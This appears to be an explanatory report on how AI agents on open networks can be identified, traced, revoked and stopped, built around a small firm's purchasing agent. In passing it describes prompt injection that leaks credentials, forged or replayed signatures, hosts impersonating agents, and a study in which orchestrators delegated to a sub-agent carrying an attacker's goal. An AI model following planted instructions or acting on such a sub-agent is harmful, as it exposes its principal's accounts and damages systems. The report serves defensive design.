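# Identity binding, revocation and kill switches for AI agents on open networks

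## What an agent on an open network consists of, and where it can be stopped

An AI agent is an AI model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions as well as produce text. For example, an agent can log in to a supplier's website and order plywood, rather than just explain how to order it. Agents now act on public websites and services that belong to many unrelated organisations, which often cannot tell who is behind an agent's request or how to stop the agent.

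Engineers and policy researchers have proposed three controls. Identity binding is a checkable link between an agent and something accountable, such as a cryptographic key, a device or a legal person. Revocation cancels an agent's credential or permission before it expires. A kill switch stops the agent from running. Each control acts on a different part of the agent and requires different people to cooperate.

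### The parts of an agent

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy article from the maker of the Claude models, divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. The model supplies the reasoning. The harness is the program around the model, including the model's instructions and limits. Tools are the outside services the model can use, such as email or a company's expense software. The environment is where the agent runs, including the files and systems it can reach from there.

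The harness starts the loop by sending the model a text that contains the task, the instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with text, which may include a request to use a tool, for example to fetch a web page. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends everything back. This repeats until the task is finished or the agent needs a decision from a person. Nobody writes out the steps beforehand. In Anthropic's example, an agent filing travel expenses finds that a hotel bill exceeds a nightly cap but does not have the amount of the cap, so it asks whether it may look up the company's expense policy before trying again.

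The model only returns text. The harness carries out every action, such as opening a website, and the host is whoever controls the machine the harness runs on. If the model stops replying, the harness has nothing new to carry out. The host can also stop the agent by shutting down the harness, because the model cannot act without it.

An agent also needs credentials, which are data that prove an identity or a permission, and someone else can copy and use them. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering article about a service that runs agents for customers, describes an early design that kept credentials in the same container as the code the model wrote. An attacker could steal the tokens by hiding instructions in a web page that got the model to reveal the contents of its environment. The attacker could then use the tokens to start new sessions and delegate work to them. Anthropic's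 engineers moved the credentials to a vault outside the container, and a separate program now fetches them when a tool call needs them. This matters when choosing controls, because shutting down an agent does not disable credentials that someone else has copied.

### A purchasing agent for a small firm

Take a joinery workshop with six employees that uses an agent to buy its materials. The workshop rents the agent from a hosting company, whose server runs the harness. The harness sends its calls to a model that another company runs in its own data centre. Every Monday the agent reads the stock list and then deals with three outside services:

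- a wholesaler's ordering interface, where the workshop has a trade account;
- a payment service, which checked the owner's identity documents when the workshop signed up;
- a carrier's public booking page, which gives a delivery slot to anyone who types in an address and a phone number.

Finding a slot can take many attempts, so the agent starts a sub-agent, a second agent that does only this job. Passing on part of one's authority like this is called delegation.

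The workshop is the principal, the party the agent acts for. The hosting company is the host, and the company that runs the model is the model provider. The wholesaler, the payment service and the carrier are relying services, which must each decide whether to accept the agent's requests.

Suppose the sub-agent misreads the carrier's confirmation page as an error message and keeps booking until it has taken every van for the week. A florist who uses the same carrier cannot send out her orders. She is a harmed outsider who has no contract with the workshop, the hosting company or the model provider, and no reason to suspect that an agent is involved.

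One company may fill several of these roles. In Anthropic's managed service, the customer sets the task, the tools and the limits, while Anthropic supplies the model and runs the agent, so the model provider is also the host. The workshop could instead download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy and run, and run it on an office computer. The workshop would then be both principal and host, and no model provider could cut off its access to the model.

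### Keys, certificates and tokens

A key pair consists of two mathematically related numbers, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that the owner gives to anyone who wants it. The owner uses the private key to compute a digital signature over a message, and anyone with the public key can check it. A valid signature shows that a holder of the private key signed that exact message, but it does not give the holder's name, so naming the holder takes a certificate. The *Glossary* of digital identity terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a public-key certificate as a document that a certificate authority signs and that binds an identifier to a public key. A certificate's reliability depends on how carefully the authority checked that the identifier belongs to the key's owner.

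An access token is a string that represents a permission in OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to an account. *RFC 6750*, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many internet standards, explains that software presents the token instead of the account owner's credentials. A token has a scope and a lifetime. For example, the wholesaler might give the workshop's agent a token that covers orders up to €800 and lasts a day.

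A draft of IETF's *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021) explains why giving the agent a password would be worse than giving it a token. To shut out one program, the owner would have to change the password, which would shut out every other program that uses it. A leak from any of these programs would also expose everything the password protects. But many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy.

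These tools serve three purposes that are easily confused. Authentication establishes who is making a request. In NIST's definition, a claimant proves control of something that belongs to a particular account, such as a key or a password. Authorisation is the decision to grant access. Accountability, which NIST defines in several related ways, means that one can trace an action to a single entity or, in one version, to individuals who may then have to answer for it.

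A service can manage the first two without the third. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. When agents share a key, authentication succeeds but the log does not show which agent acted. Partly for this reason, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed a separate identifier for each running instance.

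*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) explains that AI agents are not legal entities, so accountability requires linking them to a person or a corporation. The paper compares this arrangement to licence plates and vehicle registries. It defines identity binding as authenticating an identity and then linking it to the agent or its actions. The identity need not be public, and access could be limited to authorised parties, for instance when legal action requires it.

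An agent also needs new authorisation each time it crosses from one organisation to another. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes a grant, which gives an agent part of the user's authority under stated conditions, from an approval, which explicitly confirms a sensitive step. The owner's standing instruction to spend up to €800 is a grant, and her tap on a screen to confirm a €2,000 saw is an approval. Neither determines what the agent may do elsewhere. Permission to read the stock list does not include permission to send it to the wholesaler, and somebody must separately authorise giving the delivery address to the sub-agent.

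### What makes a network open

Most of this is manageable inside one company. NIST calls a set of systems under common administrative and access control a "security domain". An administrator of such a domain can issue an identity to every agent, require every internal service to check it, and withdraw it everywhere at once.

An open network has no such administrator. No single authority can order the workshop, the wholesaler and the carrier to recognise a certificate or cancel a token. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, observes that browser agents work on sites whose owners may have no relationship with the agent's developer and no way to negotiate terms with it. Vint Cerf, who co-designed the protocol that connects the internet's separate networks, has joined the advisory council of a project on agent identity for much the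 same reason. According to The Next Web's *A father of the internet wants to give AI agents an identity*, businesses want agents that deal directly with other firms' agents but have no shared way to prove who owns an agent or who answers for it.

A service on an open network also has no general duty to check who is calling, though some services must. Banks have to identify their customers under know-your-customer rules, so an agent's payment leads back to a verified account holder. Chan and colleagues note that other services can attribute an action only to a pseudonymous internet user. The carrier in the example has no accounts, so it cannot do even that.

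Such a service can observe only limited information about a visitor. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) lists four kinds of signal: the name that the visiting software declares, its network address, the technical fingerprint of its connection and browser, and its behaviour over time. The declared name is text that anyone can type, yet some sites act on it. Chen and colleagues sent the 10,000 most popular sites requests that were identical except for the name. When the name was ChatGPT-User, which belongs to an OpenAI fetcher, 21% of the sites refused the request, compared with 0.5% when it was Firefox.

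They also tried a genuine fetcher, which Anthropic operates from a published network address. It received 77% of the pages that had been denied to an impostor using the same name. So some sites on the open web already check identity, using lists of addresses that large vendors publish. An agent on a small hosting company's server is not on those lists, and it gains more from posing as an ordinary browser than from declaring itself. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found that 7 of the 30 agents they studied published stable names and address ranges that a site could verify, while 6 used browser-like names and home or local network addresses. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically.

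### Where the purchasing agent can be stopped

The sub-agent is still booking vans. The table sets out what each party could do about it.

| Party | What it can see | What it can switch off | What may carry on regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop (principal) | The task, the agent's reports, its own accounts | The agent, if the host provides a stop button; the permissions it gave; its own accounts | A sub-agent that the stop button does not reach |
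| Hosting company (host) | Running programs, network traffic, usually a log of actions | Both agents, or their network connection | Copies on other machines; stolen tokens |
| Model provider | Text going into and out of the model; the customer account that pays for it | That customer's access to the model | Actions already in the queue; a harness that switches to another model |
| Wholesaler, payment service | Requests that carry the workshop's tokens | Those tokens; the workshop's account | Everything the agent does elsewhere |
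| Carrier | A network address, a declared name, behaviour, the contents of the form | Requests from that address | Requests from a new address |
| Florist (harmed outsider) | A full booking calendar | Nothing | Everything |

A kill switch works only if someone controls the machine or the model and knows that there is something to stop. The workshop's owner will reach for the stop button if she notices the problem. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four others run autonomously but had no documented way to do either, and some business platforms let the customer only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Zhou and Zhang also warn that a delegated agent can continue after its parent changes plan, and here the button may halt the parent while the sub-agent goes on booking. The hosting company can end both programs if its records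 show that one started the other. The model provider can cut off both if they use the same customer account, but it sees only text and may not know that the bookings are a mistake.

Revocation works only if services check whether a permission is still valid. If the owner cancels the agent's tokens, a wholesaler that looks up the token's status with every order will refuse the agent's next order for hinges. A service that checks only the signature and the expiry date will keep accepting the token until that date. The exposure window is the time from an agent's first harmful act until no service accepts its credentials, and its length depends on the slowest service to check. Revocation has no effect at the carrier's booking page, which never required a token, so the agent could still book vans.

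Identity binding works only when services ask for identity, so a certificate naming the workshop would be of no use on a page that doesn't request one. If the carrier had required proof of a responsible firm before accepting a tenth booking, it could have called the workshop within minutes. As things stand, its staff can see that the requests come from a hosting company's address. They can block the address, which may also shut out the host's other customers, or they can complain to the host and wait for someone there to match the booking times against its logs.

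Identity binding lets the carrier know whom to call, but that person can stop the agent only if they have a token to cancel or a program to shut down. Otsuka and colleagues also stress that a credential which verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do, since the same model can respond differently to the same input. The workshop's sub-agent could have misread the confirmation page even with valid credentials.

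Stopping the program also does not undo what it has already done. The bookings stand until the carrier cancels them, and an order the wholesaler has accepted will still arrive on Thursday.

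## Proving which agent is acting and on whose authority

An aircraft's tail number lets an inspector look up that aircraft's maintenance record. Chan and colleagues proposed something similar for AI agents in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), the first full scheme of its kind. Each ID contains a unique string, called an identifier, and attributes, which are any facts that could matter to someone dealing with the agent. Attributes might include the company that runs the agent, its safety certificates or its past incidents.

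The identifier belongs to an instance, which is roughly one user's session with an AI system. Two instances of the same model can behave differently, for example when an attacker has hijacked one. An instance's identifier can also link to the instance that started it. If the identifier of the workshop's sub-agent had included this link, the carrier could have seen that all the bookings came from one purchasing agent.

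An attacker could alter an agent's ID in transit, forge one in a reputable company's name, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. An encrypted connection prevents alteration, and a digital signature exposes forgery. The last of these is harder to prevent, because the service receiving the ID needs evidence that ties it to the agent sending the request. Even with that evidence, the service has to trust whoever wrote the ID.

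Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people. For instance, a payment service might slow down agents that have no ID but should still let them in.

### One signed request, from key to check

Web Bot Auth is a protocol for signing ordinary web requests so that a site can recognise the software that sent them. An IETF working group is developing it, and the text of 1 September 2026, by Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, was still a draft intended to become a standard. Suppose the workshop's hosting company adopts it:

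1. The hosting company creates a key pair and publishes the public key in a file at a fixed location on its own domain.
2. When the agent wants to open the carrier's booking page, the harness puts together the carrier's domain name, the hosting company's domain name, the time, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the public key. It signs all of this with the private key.
3. The harness sends the request with the signature and these details in three extra header lines.
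4. The carrier's server reads the hosting company's domain from the header and fetches the key file from it, unless the server already has a recent copy. It picks the key that matches the fingerprint.
5. The server checks the signature and the expiry time. It then applies whatever rule the carrier has set for that domain, such as a limit of ten bookings a day.

Publishing a key file would help small hosts in particular, because it costs almost nothing. The sites that now verify agents mostly rely on lists of network addresses from large vendors, and Meunier and Major note that buying a dedicated block of addresses is slow and expensive.

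A valid signature ties the request to the hosting company's domain, but it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. The draft recommends a separate key for each automated client, because agents that share a key look alike to the carrier. It also recommends separate key files for agents that a host wants to distinguish.

The signature can also be reused. At a minimum, it covers the name of the site but not the page or the contents of a form. Anyone who obtains a signed request could therefore change the delivery address and resend the request to the carrier until the signature expires, which the draft recommends should happen within 24 hours. The harness can prevent this by also signing the page address and a digest of the form. Meunier and Major left these additions optional, partly because most automated traffic only fetches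 pages and has no form to protect.

The carrier could also attribute a request to the wrong party if its server looks up stored keys by fingerprint alone. An attacker could publish a key on their own domain and send the carrier one signed request, so that the server stores the key. The attacker could then sign a second request with the same key but name the hosting company's domain, and the server would accept the signature and attribute the request to the hosting company. The hosting company could neither notice nor stop this, because the carrier would never fetch its key file. The draft therefore requires servers to store each key together with the address it came from.

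Since the carrier recognises the domain and not the key, the hosting company can replace its keys without losing its reputation. But anyone who takes over the domain could also publish a new key and inherit that reputation. Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, rejects domain names as permanent identities because people lease them, let them lapse and lose them to new owners. An operator with a bad reputation can just as easily move to a new domain. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent that, since they designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them.

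### Passing authority to the sub-agent

Web Bot Auth does not handle delegation. A request can carry two signatures, and the second can cover the first, but this proves only that the first signature was there, not that one signer authorised the other.

The carrier would need a chain of signed grants to check the sub-agent's authority. The workshop's owner signs a grant that lets her agent's key spend up to €800 on materials and arrange delivery. The agent signs a smaller grant that lets the sub-agent's key book one delivery slot with this carrier this week. The sub-agent sends both grants with its booking and signs the request with its own key. The carrier checks that each signature belongs to the party named in the grant before it, and that no grant allows more than the one before it.

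Otsuka and colleagues treat this last condition, that each step must narrow the permissions, as the defining rule of delegated identity. In this case, the sub-agent had authority for only one booking, so a carrier that kept count could have refused the second. If the agent had instead given the sub-agent a copy of its own token, the sub-agent could also have ordered timber from the wholesaler.

According to Otsuka and colleagues, no deployed standard lets a service check a delegation chain of several steps. OAuth works well for the single step from an owner to her agent, but it has no method for chains and no agreed way to map its permission names to the actions an agent can take. The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, leaves identity to other systems. Google's Agent2Agent protocol provides signed descriptions of agents but leaves authorisation to other systems.

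The OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online login, has proposed a method for agents to act openly on a person's behalf. It relies on asking the person for consent, which Otsuka and colleagues think cannot keep up with agents. The workshop's owner would not want to confirm every slot the sub-agent tries, so a grant with a firm limit suits her better.

South and others have proposed delegated credentials for personal agents that act across several services. But *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) points out that neither this proposal nor earlier ones can show that the agent itself produced an action. The host usually controls the agent's software and keys, so the host could write an order itself and sign it in the agent's name.

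### Checking what ran when the host may be dishonest

VET (verifiable execution traces) treats the host as the adversary. The host may replace the model, change what the agent reads, or forge or hide some of the agent's output. Grigor and colleagues assume only that the host cannot break standard cryptography or corrupt the outside services that the agent uses, such as the model provider. They cite cases in which developers impersonated their own agents for financial gain. A dishonest hosting company could change the orders of the workshop's agent to favour a wholesaler that pays the company commission.

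Under VET, each agent has an identity document that lists its model, its tools and a method for checking each of them. The agent's identifier is a hash of this document (a short fingerprint calculated from its contents), so a different model or tool produces a different identifier. This addresses a fraud described in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026), in which an operator registers a valid identity, builds a good reputation and then secretly switches to a malicious model.

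Each output comes with proof that the listed parts produced it. VET supports several kinds of proof, and three matter most here.

Trusted hardware is a sealed area of a processor that runs a program where the machine's owner can't tamper with it, and signs a statement of which program it ran. Grigor and colleagues estimate that running a program this way takes between 1 and 1.3 times as long as an ordinary run. It suits a host that runs an open-weight model on its own machine. Anyone checking the statement has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and attackers have extracted keys from such hardware. A sealed program can also relay messages between an agent and an outside service and attest to them. In tests, the relay increased the time of a call by at most 18%, but it handles the messages unencrypted, so it suits public data such as prices better than passwords.

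A succinct cryptographic proof is a short mathematical demonstration that a computation gave a particular result. It requires no trust in the hardware that ran the computation, but it is slow to produce. The paper reports about 15 seconds per token, or unit of output, for a network with 61,000 parameters, and large language models have billions of parameters.

A Web Proof shows what an outside service, such as the model provider, sent back to the agent. It needs a notary, an independent party that helps the host set up an encrypted connection to the model provider. Neither the host nor the notary can complete the connection alone, and only the host can read what passes through it. After the exchange, the notary signs a fingerprint of it. The host can then show the wholesaler the model's decision on the order and keep the rest private, including the password for the model. The wholesaler checks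 the visible part against the notary's signature. The model provider does not have to change anything.

Grigor and colleagues chose Web Proofs for calls that contain secrets and report that these calls typically take less than three times as long as direct calls. This holds for short exchanges. Across five models, the first message took 1.2 to 1.8 times as long as a direct call, but the 32nd took 1.9 to 7.9 times as long, with four of the five models above three. With Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, a direct call took 1.8 seconds, the first message with a proof took 2.5 seconds and the 32nd took 6.6 seconds.

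The delay grows as a conversation gets longer, because the agent resends the whole conversation with every call and the notary has more to process. A few extra seconds hardly matter for a weekly order of plywood, but they would add up for a sub-agent that tries dozens of delivery slots in one long conversation. The harness could limit the delay by summarising older messages.

VET cannot force a host to pass on the agent's output. If the agent reports that an order has gone wrong, the host can hold the message back, and the workshop will not know it existed. The host can also delay outputs or choose which ones to show. It can present an old proof again, because nothing in the proof shows that it is recent. Someone who stole the notary's key could forge proofs.

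VET also assumes that the model provider runs the model it advertises. It covers only one model that calls its tools in sequence, and Grigor and colleagues leave agents that start other agents to future work. So VET could support the workshop's plywood order but not yet the chain of events that filled the carrier's calendar.

### The price of 10,000 identities

An identifier under VET refers to a configuration, and any number of running copies can share it. Anyone can also create more keys. One party can therefore easily create identities and pose as many different parties, which is called a Sybil attack. If the carrier allows ten bookings per identity, an operator with 10,000 identities can make 100,000 bookings.

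Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can register valid identities and copy models at negligible cost. They expect attackers to use swarms of agents to manipulate markets, escape bad reputations and exhaust a service's resources. Each agent would pass an identity check because its identity is valid.

With software alone, 10,000 identities cost almost nothing. An ordinary laptop can generate 10,000 key pairs in seconds. Web Bot Auth also requires a separate address for each identity, but one domain can supply them all, because the protocol can treat different pages or subdomains as different identifiers. The carrier could instead apply its limit to the whole domain. The operator would then need 10,000 domains, which would cost €100,000 at an assumed €10 each, but all the honest customers of a hosting company would also have to share one limit.

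In a draft, Christopher Drake of 1id.com proposes making identities scarce by tying them to physical devices. He wrote it as an individual, and no IETF working group has adopted it, though 1id.com has built an implementation. The highest of the draft's five tiers, "sovereign", uses the trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip found in many computers. The next, "portable", uses a security token or smart card that the owner can carry.

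To enrol a TPM, a registrar first checks the manufacturer's certificate for a key built into the chip. It then encrypts a random secret that only this chip can recover, and has the chip create a second key for everyday use. The chip's responses prove that both keys are in the same device. The registrar computes a fingerprint of the built-in key and looks it up in a single worldwide index. If the chip already backs another identity, the registrar refuses to enrol it. The index keeps the fingerprint even after the owner retires the identity, so nobody can use the same chip to start again under a new one.

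The draft's rules are detailed because small gaps would let one chip enrol more than once, and identities would no longer be scarce. A TPM often has certificates for several keys, and a registrar that accepted any of them would give its owner several identities, so the draft allows only one specified type of key. It also requires a single index, since a second one would let each chip enrol twice.

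At an assumed price of €50 per security token, the attacker would pay €500,000 for 10,000 tokens and have to enrol each one separately. The workshop would pay €50 for the one token it needs.

This calculation assumes that the attacker buys the devices, but someone with malware on thousands of office computers might be able to enrol the chips in those. A dishonest registrar could also issue identities without checking any hardware, and services would have to rely on the registrar's word. The expense deters attackers only if a service turns away identities from the cheaper tiers or gives them much lower limits.

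Many agents, probably including the workshop's, also run on rented virtual machines, where a "TPM" is software that the cloud operator can create at will. The workshop's agent could then reach a scarce tier only if someone plugged a token into a real machine for it. Drake wrote in the April 2026 version that each identity requires its own device, but that version also allowed software-only agents at a lower tier. The October version claims one identity per physical device only for the sovereign and portable tiers, which is easier to defend but covers fewer agents.

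The registry's record also does not include a name or contact details for the operator. The carrier would know it was dealing with the same identity as last week, but not whom to contact.

### Why a proven identity is not evidence of good conduct

Drake acknowledged in the May 2026 version that "hardware tier alone does not establish trustworthiness". A new identity on the best hardware has no history, while a software identity may have years of good behaviour. A service can account for this distinction in its rules, but an AI agent choosing between other agents may overlook it.

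*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an agent relies on the identities of the agents it works with. In each task, an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to others, could consult four sub-agents. The researchers gave one of them a risky private goal, such as following an attacker's instructions, while the other three served the user. The orchestrator could not change any files itself, so harm was possible only through a sub-agent it had authorised.

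The orchestrator usually saw labels for the sub-agents. A label could show a sub-agent's model, its tier (a maker's top model or a cheaper one) or whether it was from the orchestrator's model family. The researchers hid or switched the labels in some tasks. They built 1,890 tasks and ran eight orchestrator models in up to three harnesses (OpenCode, OpenClaw and Pi). This produced 27,826 valid runs across 16 combinations of model and harness.

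The orchestrator obtained the risky sub-agent's response in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were true, and in 74.6% when the researchers reversed them. In one run, the user asked for more disk space, and an installed cleaning tool was set to delete every cache directory. The orchestrator gave the job to an outside sub-agent labelled as a member of the orchestrator's own family. That sub-agent ran the tool, and another sub-agent checked the work only after the deletion.

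When another sub-agent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still acted on the risky one in 72.0% of cases on average. In tasks where one response recommended something dangerous, a safer response was also present 84.0% of the time but decided the outcome only 25.0% of the time.

Attestation, which is signed evidence that an identity is genuine, should prevent false labels. Mao and colleagues compared three defences using one orchestrator model, Minimax-M3. They hid the labels, used attestation to prove the labels were genuine, or made the orchestrator arrange a check before any sub-agent changed the files. The table gives the score for harm remaining at the end of a run, where higher is worse.

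| Harness | No defence | Labels hidden | Labels proved genuine | Check before acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Proving the labels raised the final harm in all three harnesses, although the rise of 0.2 in OpenClaw is too small to mean much. Mao and colleagues explain that attestation keeps the label in view and makes it more convincing. The label can be accurate about the model without describing the instructions the model has received, which were the source of the danger here.

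Hiding the labels worked better overall than attestation, improving 20 of the 24 results across eight measures in each of three harnesses. The score for missing or spreading a risk fell by 6.2 to 9.1 points, but final harm rose slightly in OpenCode and Pi. Attestation also had some benefits, improving six of the eight measures in Pi.

These results come from one orchestrator model, and the labels described model brands, not accountable owners. They are a good reason not to treat a proven name as a sign of safety, but they don't count against using the name to find out whom to call, which is what the carrier needed.

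A check before acting improved six of the eight measures in OpenCode and Pi, but only two in OpenClaw, where the harness often failed to return the safer responses to the orchestrator. In OpenCode, the check also raised the average time per task from 153 to 341 seconds. In the main OpenCode runs, when the orchestrator had heard from all four sub-agents and corrected itself before the first action, the risk still spread in 13.4% of tasks, compared with 56.5% when it corrected itself after that action.

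## Tracing an agent to a legal person without exposing everyone

The florist whose orders never left her shop may want the workshop to pay for them. If the carrier had accepted only signed bookings, it could give her the public key that matches every signature. But a court needs a defendant it can order to pay, and the key does not reveal which person or organisation that is.

Tracing an agent means using its identifier to find the legal person behind it. The hard part is doing this for the few agents that cause harm without giving every website the name of everyone who uses an agent.

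### From a booking to a defendant

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a legal claim over an agent's action requires linking the action to the agent and the agent to a person.

To link a booking to an agent, the carrier has to keep a record showing that the agent's key signed that booking. A minimal Web Bot Auth signature doesn't cover the contents of the form, so it would show that someone with the key contacted the carrier, but not that they booked every van.

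A service can ask for a signature once per session, on every call or on every message. More signatures give better evidence, but they also give the service a fuller history of what each agent does there. Harm that involves no signed request leaves only ordinary evidence, such as server logs and witnesses.

To link the agent to a person, somebody has to check the owner's identity and record which agent is hers. The workshop's hosting company may have a name on an invoice but may have checked only a payment card.

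He and colleagues consider three other kinds of accountability and find that none of them gives a harmed party a remedy. Even if the carrier monitored the agent closely, lowered its reputation score and blocked its next request, the florist would still have nobody to claim from. They conclude that only a path to a legal person has legal force. This is a little too strong, since the carrier could take a deposit from each agent and use it to compensate the florist without knowing who the owner is. But a deposit covers losses only up to its amount, and a large one would keep out small firms like the workshop.

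### What a service learns from an anonymous credential

A certificate naming the workshop would let the florist know whom to sue, but it would also reveal the workshop's name to every site the agent visits. An anonymous credential lets its holder prove a certified fact, such as being a registered business, without revealing a name.

The issuer checks the holder and signs a set of facts about them. The holder never shows this signature to anyone. For each request, the holder's software computes a new mathematical proof that the holder has the issuer's valid signature on a set of facts that includes the one the service asked about. The service learns that fact and who certified it, but not the holder's name, and it cannot tell whether two proofs came from the same holder.

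Privacy Pass, an IETF standard, reduces the idea to a single fact: an issuer was willing to vouch for this visitor, perhaps because the visitor solved a puzzle or used a device that the issuer recognises. One version uses a blind signature, in which the issuer signs something it cannot see. The issuer has a public exponent *e* and a private exponent *d* that cancel each other out, and all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large public number:

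1. The visitor's software creates a random token with fingerprint *m* and picks another random number, *r*. It sends the issuer *m* × *r*ᵉ. Because *r* is random, the issuer cannot work out *m*.
2. The issuer raises this to the power *d* and returns the result, which equals *m*ᵈ × *r*.
3. The software divides by *r*. This leaves *m*ᵈ, the issuer's signature on the token.
4. The service raises the signature to the power *e*, checks that the result is *m*, and records the token so that nobody can spend it again.

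The issuer knows how many tokens it gave each customer but not where the customer spent them. Even if the issuer and the service compare records, they cannot match a token to a customer unless other information, such as timing, reveals the link. A customer can hand tokens to someone else, so a token does not prove that its user is the person the issuer checked.

In 2024, Steven Adler and colleagues proposed personhood credentials, which an issuer gives to real people, at most one each. The holder has a stable pseudonym at each service, but services cannot link the pseudonyms. The pseudonym can be a hash of the holder's secret number and the service's name, accompanied by a proof that the issuer certified that secret. The workshop's owner would have the same pseudonym every time she dealt with the carrier and a different one with the wholesaler.

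With these pseudonyms, the carrier could limit each person to ten bookings a week, however many agents that person runs. This would make a Sybil attack much harder, although someone with credentials from several issuers could still pass as several people. Adler and colleagues also suggested using the credentials to show that an agent acts for a real person.

With either tool, the florist still can't find out whom to sue. The carrier could ban a pseudonym, but nobody could link it to a name, because the issuer never sees the pseudonym and the carrier never sees the name. A designer who wants tracing has to add it and decide who may use it.

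### Three places to keep the name

Users of the European Union's digital identity wallet hold their own credentials and choose what to disclose in each transaction. He et al. object that a user can choose to disclose nothing, that an agent making thousands of decisions cannot stop for consent each time, and that the wallet has no built-in way to trace a user who refuses to cooperate. A service that relies on the wallet can get around the first objection by refusing anonymous requests. The carrier could ask for a name before the tenth booking, and the florist could ask a court to order the carrier to disclose it. But every service that did this would hold a list of its customers' names.

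The wallet also has a privacy weakness. EU law forbids issuers to collect data that would let them track a user without permission. But according to He and colleagues, the current technical framework uses credentials that carry the same issuer signature every time the user shows them. If a service passed a credential back to the issuer, the issuer could recognise the signature and identify the user. Anonymous credentials avoid this by never showing the signature.

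Threshold schemes divide the power to unmask someone among several parties. In a typical design, each request carries the principal's encrypted name and a proof that it matches the credential. The carrier can check the proof but cannot read the name. Any *k* of the *n* parties can decrypt the name together, but no fewer can.

Adi Shamir's 1979 method splits a decryption key among several parties. Suppose the key is 7, and any two of three parties should be able to recover it. Someone draws the line *y* = 7 + 4*x* and gives each party one of its heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. Any two points determine the line, which crosses *x* = 0 at 7. A party with one point learns nothing about the key, because a line through that point could cross *x* = 0 at any height. Real systems use very large numbers and modular arithmetic, and the parties can decrypt a name without ever assembling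 the whole key.

Computation is probably not the main obstacle. In the tests for *Unlinkable and Decentralized Credential Management for Agentic AI* (2026), generating a key across several parties took 8.35 seconds and issuing a credential took 9.7 milliseconds. The institutions are a bigger worry for He and colleagues. Somebody has to manage, replace and recover the key shares for a whole country, and a legitimate trace fails if too few parties respond. They also expect the state to appoint the parties, whose independence would then depend on politics rather than mathematics.

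The third option is escrow, where the state keeps the name and releases it only through a legal process. China's system for agents works this way.

| Design | Who can unmask the principal | What stops abuse | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-held (EU wallet) | The user, and any service the user has given a name to | The user's choice; a legal ban on tracking by issuers | The user discloses nothing; an issuer and a service compare signatures |
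| State escrow (China) | A legal authority that compels two agencies | Legal procedure; separate databases | The state misuses its power over both agencies |
| Threshold | Any *k* of *n* parties acting together | Mathematics, if fewer than *k* parties are dishonest | Too few parties respond; *k* of them answer to the same government |

He and colleagues choose between the designs according to whether companies or the state pose the greater threat to the principal. They recommend escrow for a person who mainly fears companies, because it keeps the name from all of them, and a user-held design for someone who mainly fears the state. If courts cannot restrain the tracing authority, they advise "do not deploy escrow here". They concede that a threshold scheme would resist abuse better than their own system.

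### How China's system binds and traces an agent

People with a stake in the system wrote this account. Yifan He founded and runs Red Date Technology, which helped develop the platform and owns shares in the joint venture that operates it. His co-authors work for Chinese state bodies, including two that run parts of the system. They disclose these interests and admit many weaknesses, but the system is closed, so outsiders cannot check that it works as described.

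If the workshop's owner lived in China and registered an agent in her own name, she would have to run it on her own computer or cloud account, because the system assumes that the principal controls the machine.

1. **Identity check.** The owner opens an app from the State Information Center, a public institution under China's economic planning agency. The app redirects her to the national online identity service, which the Ministry of Public Security operates. The service verifies her identity, including her face. She does this once, however many agents she later registers.
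2. **Pairwise reference.** The ministry's service tells the Center that she is a real person and supplies a reference number for her. The Center always receives the same number for her, while any other organisation would receive a different one. The Center issues her a digital identifier without learning her name.
3. **Linkage credential.** She installs the Center's connector, a program that links her agent to the identity system. The agent has its own key pair, and the Center issues a credential that ties the public key to her digital identifier. The credential contains neither her name nor the reference number. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which runs the .cn domain, gives the agent a public address that looks like an email address.
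4. **Per-call proof.** When the agent books a van, the connector uses the credential to generate a fresh proof. The carrier checks that the agent belongs to a verified person and keeps the proof as a record.
5. **Trace.** After the florist complains, a legal authority takes the agent's address from the carrier's record. It compels the Center to hand over the reference number, then separately compels the ministry to turn that number into a name.

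A company would go through the same steps, except that a state register of organisations would verify it in place of the ministry.

| Party | What it holds | What it does not hold |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | Reference number and name | Any record of the agents |
| State Information Center | Reference number, digital identifier, agent's key and address | The name |
| CNNIC | Agent's address, public key and current location on the network | The name, the reference number |
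| Carrier | Agent's address and a proof for each booking | The name, the reference number, the digital identifier |
| Legal authority | Both halves, after a trace | Either half, before a trace |

He and colleagues call this split-knowledge binding. The Center's database holds the agents and the ministry's holds the names, so a thief who copied only one could not match an agent to a name. The carrier has no names to leak or sell. The split comes from the ministry's service, which could already return a reference number instead of a name. A threshold scheme would have meant rebuilding that national service.

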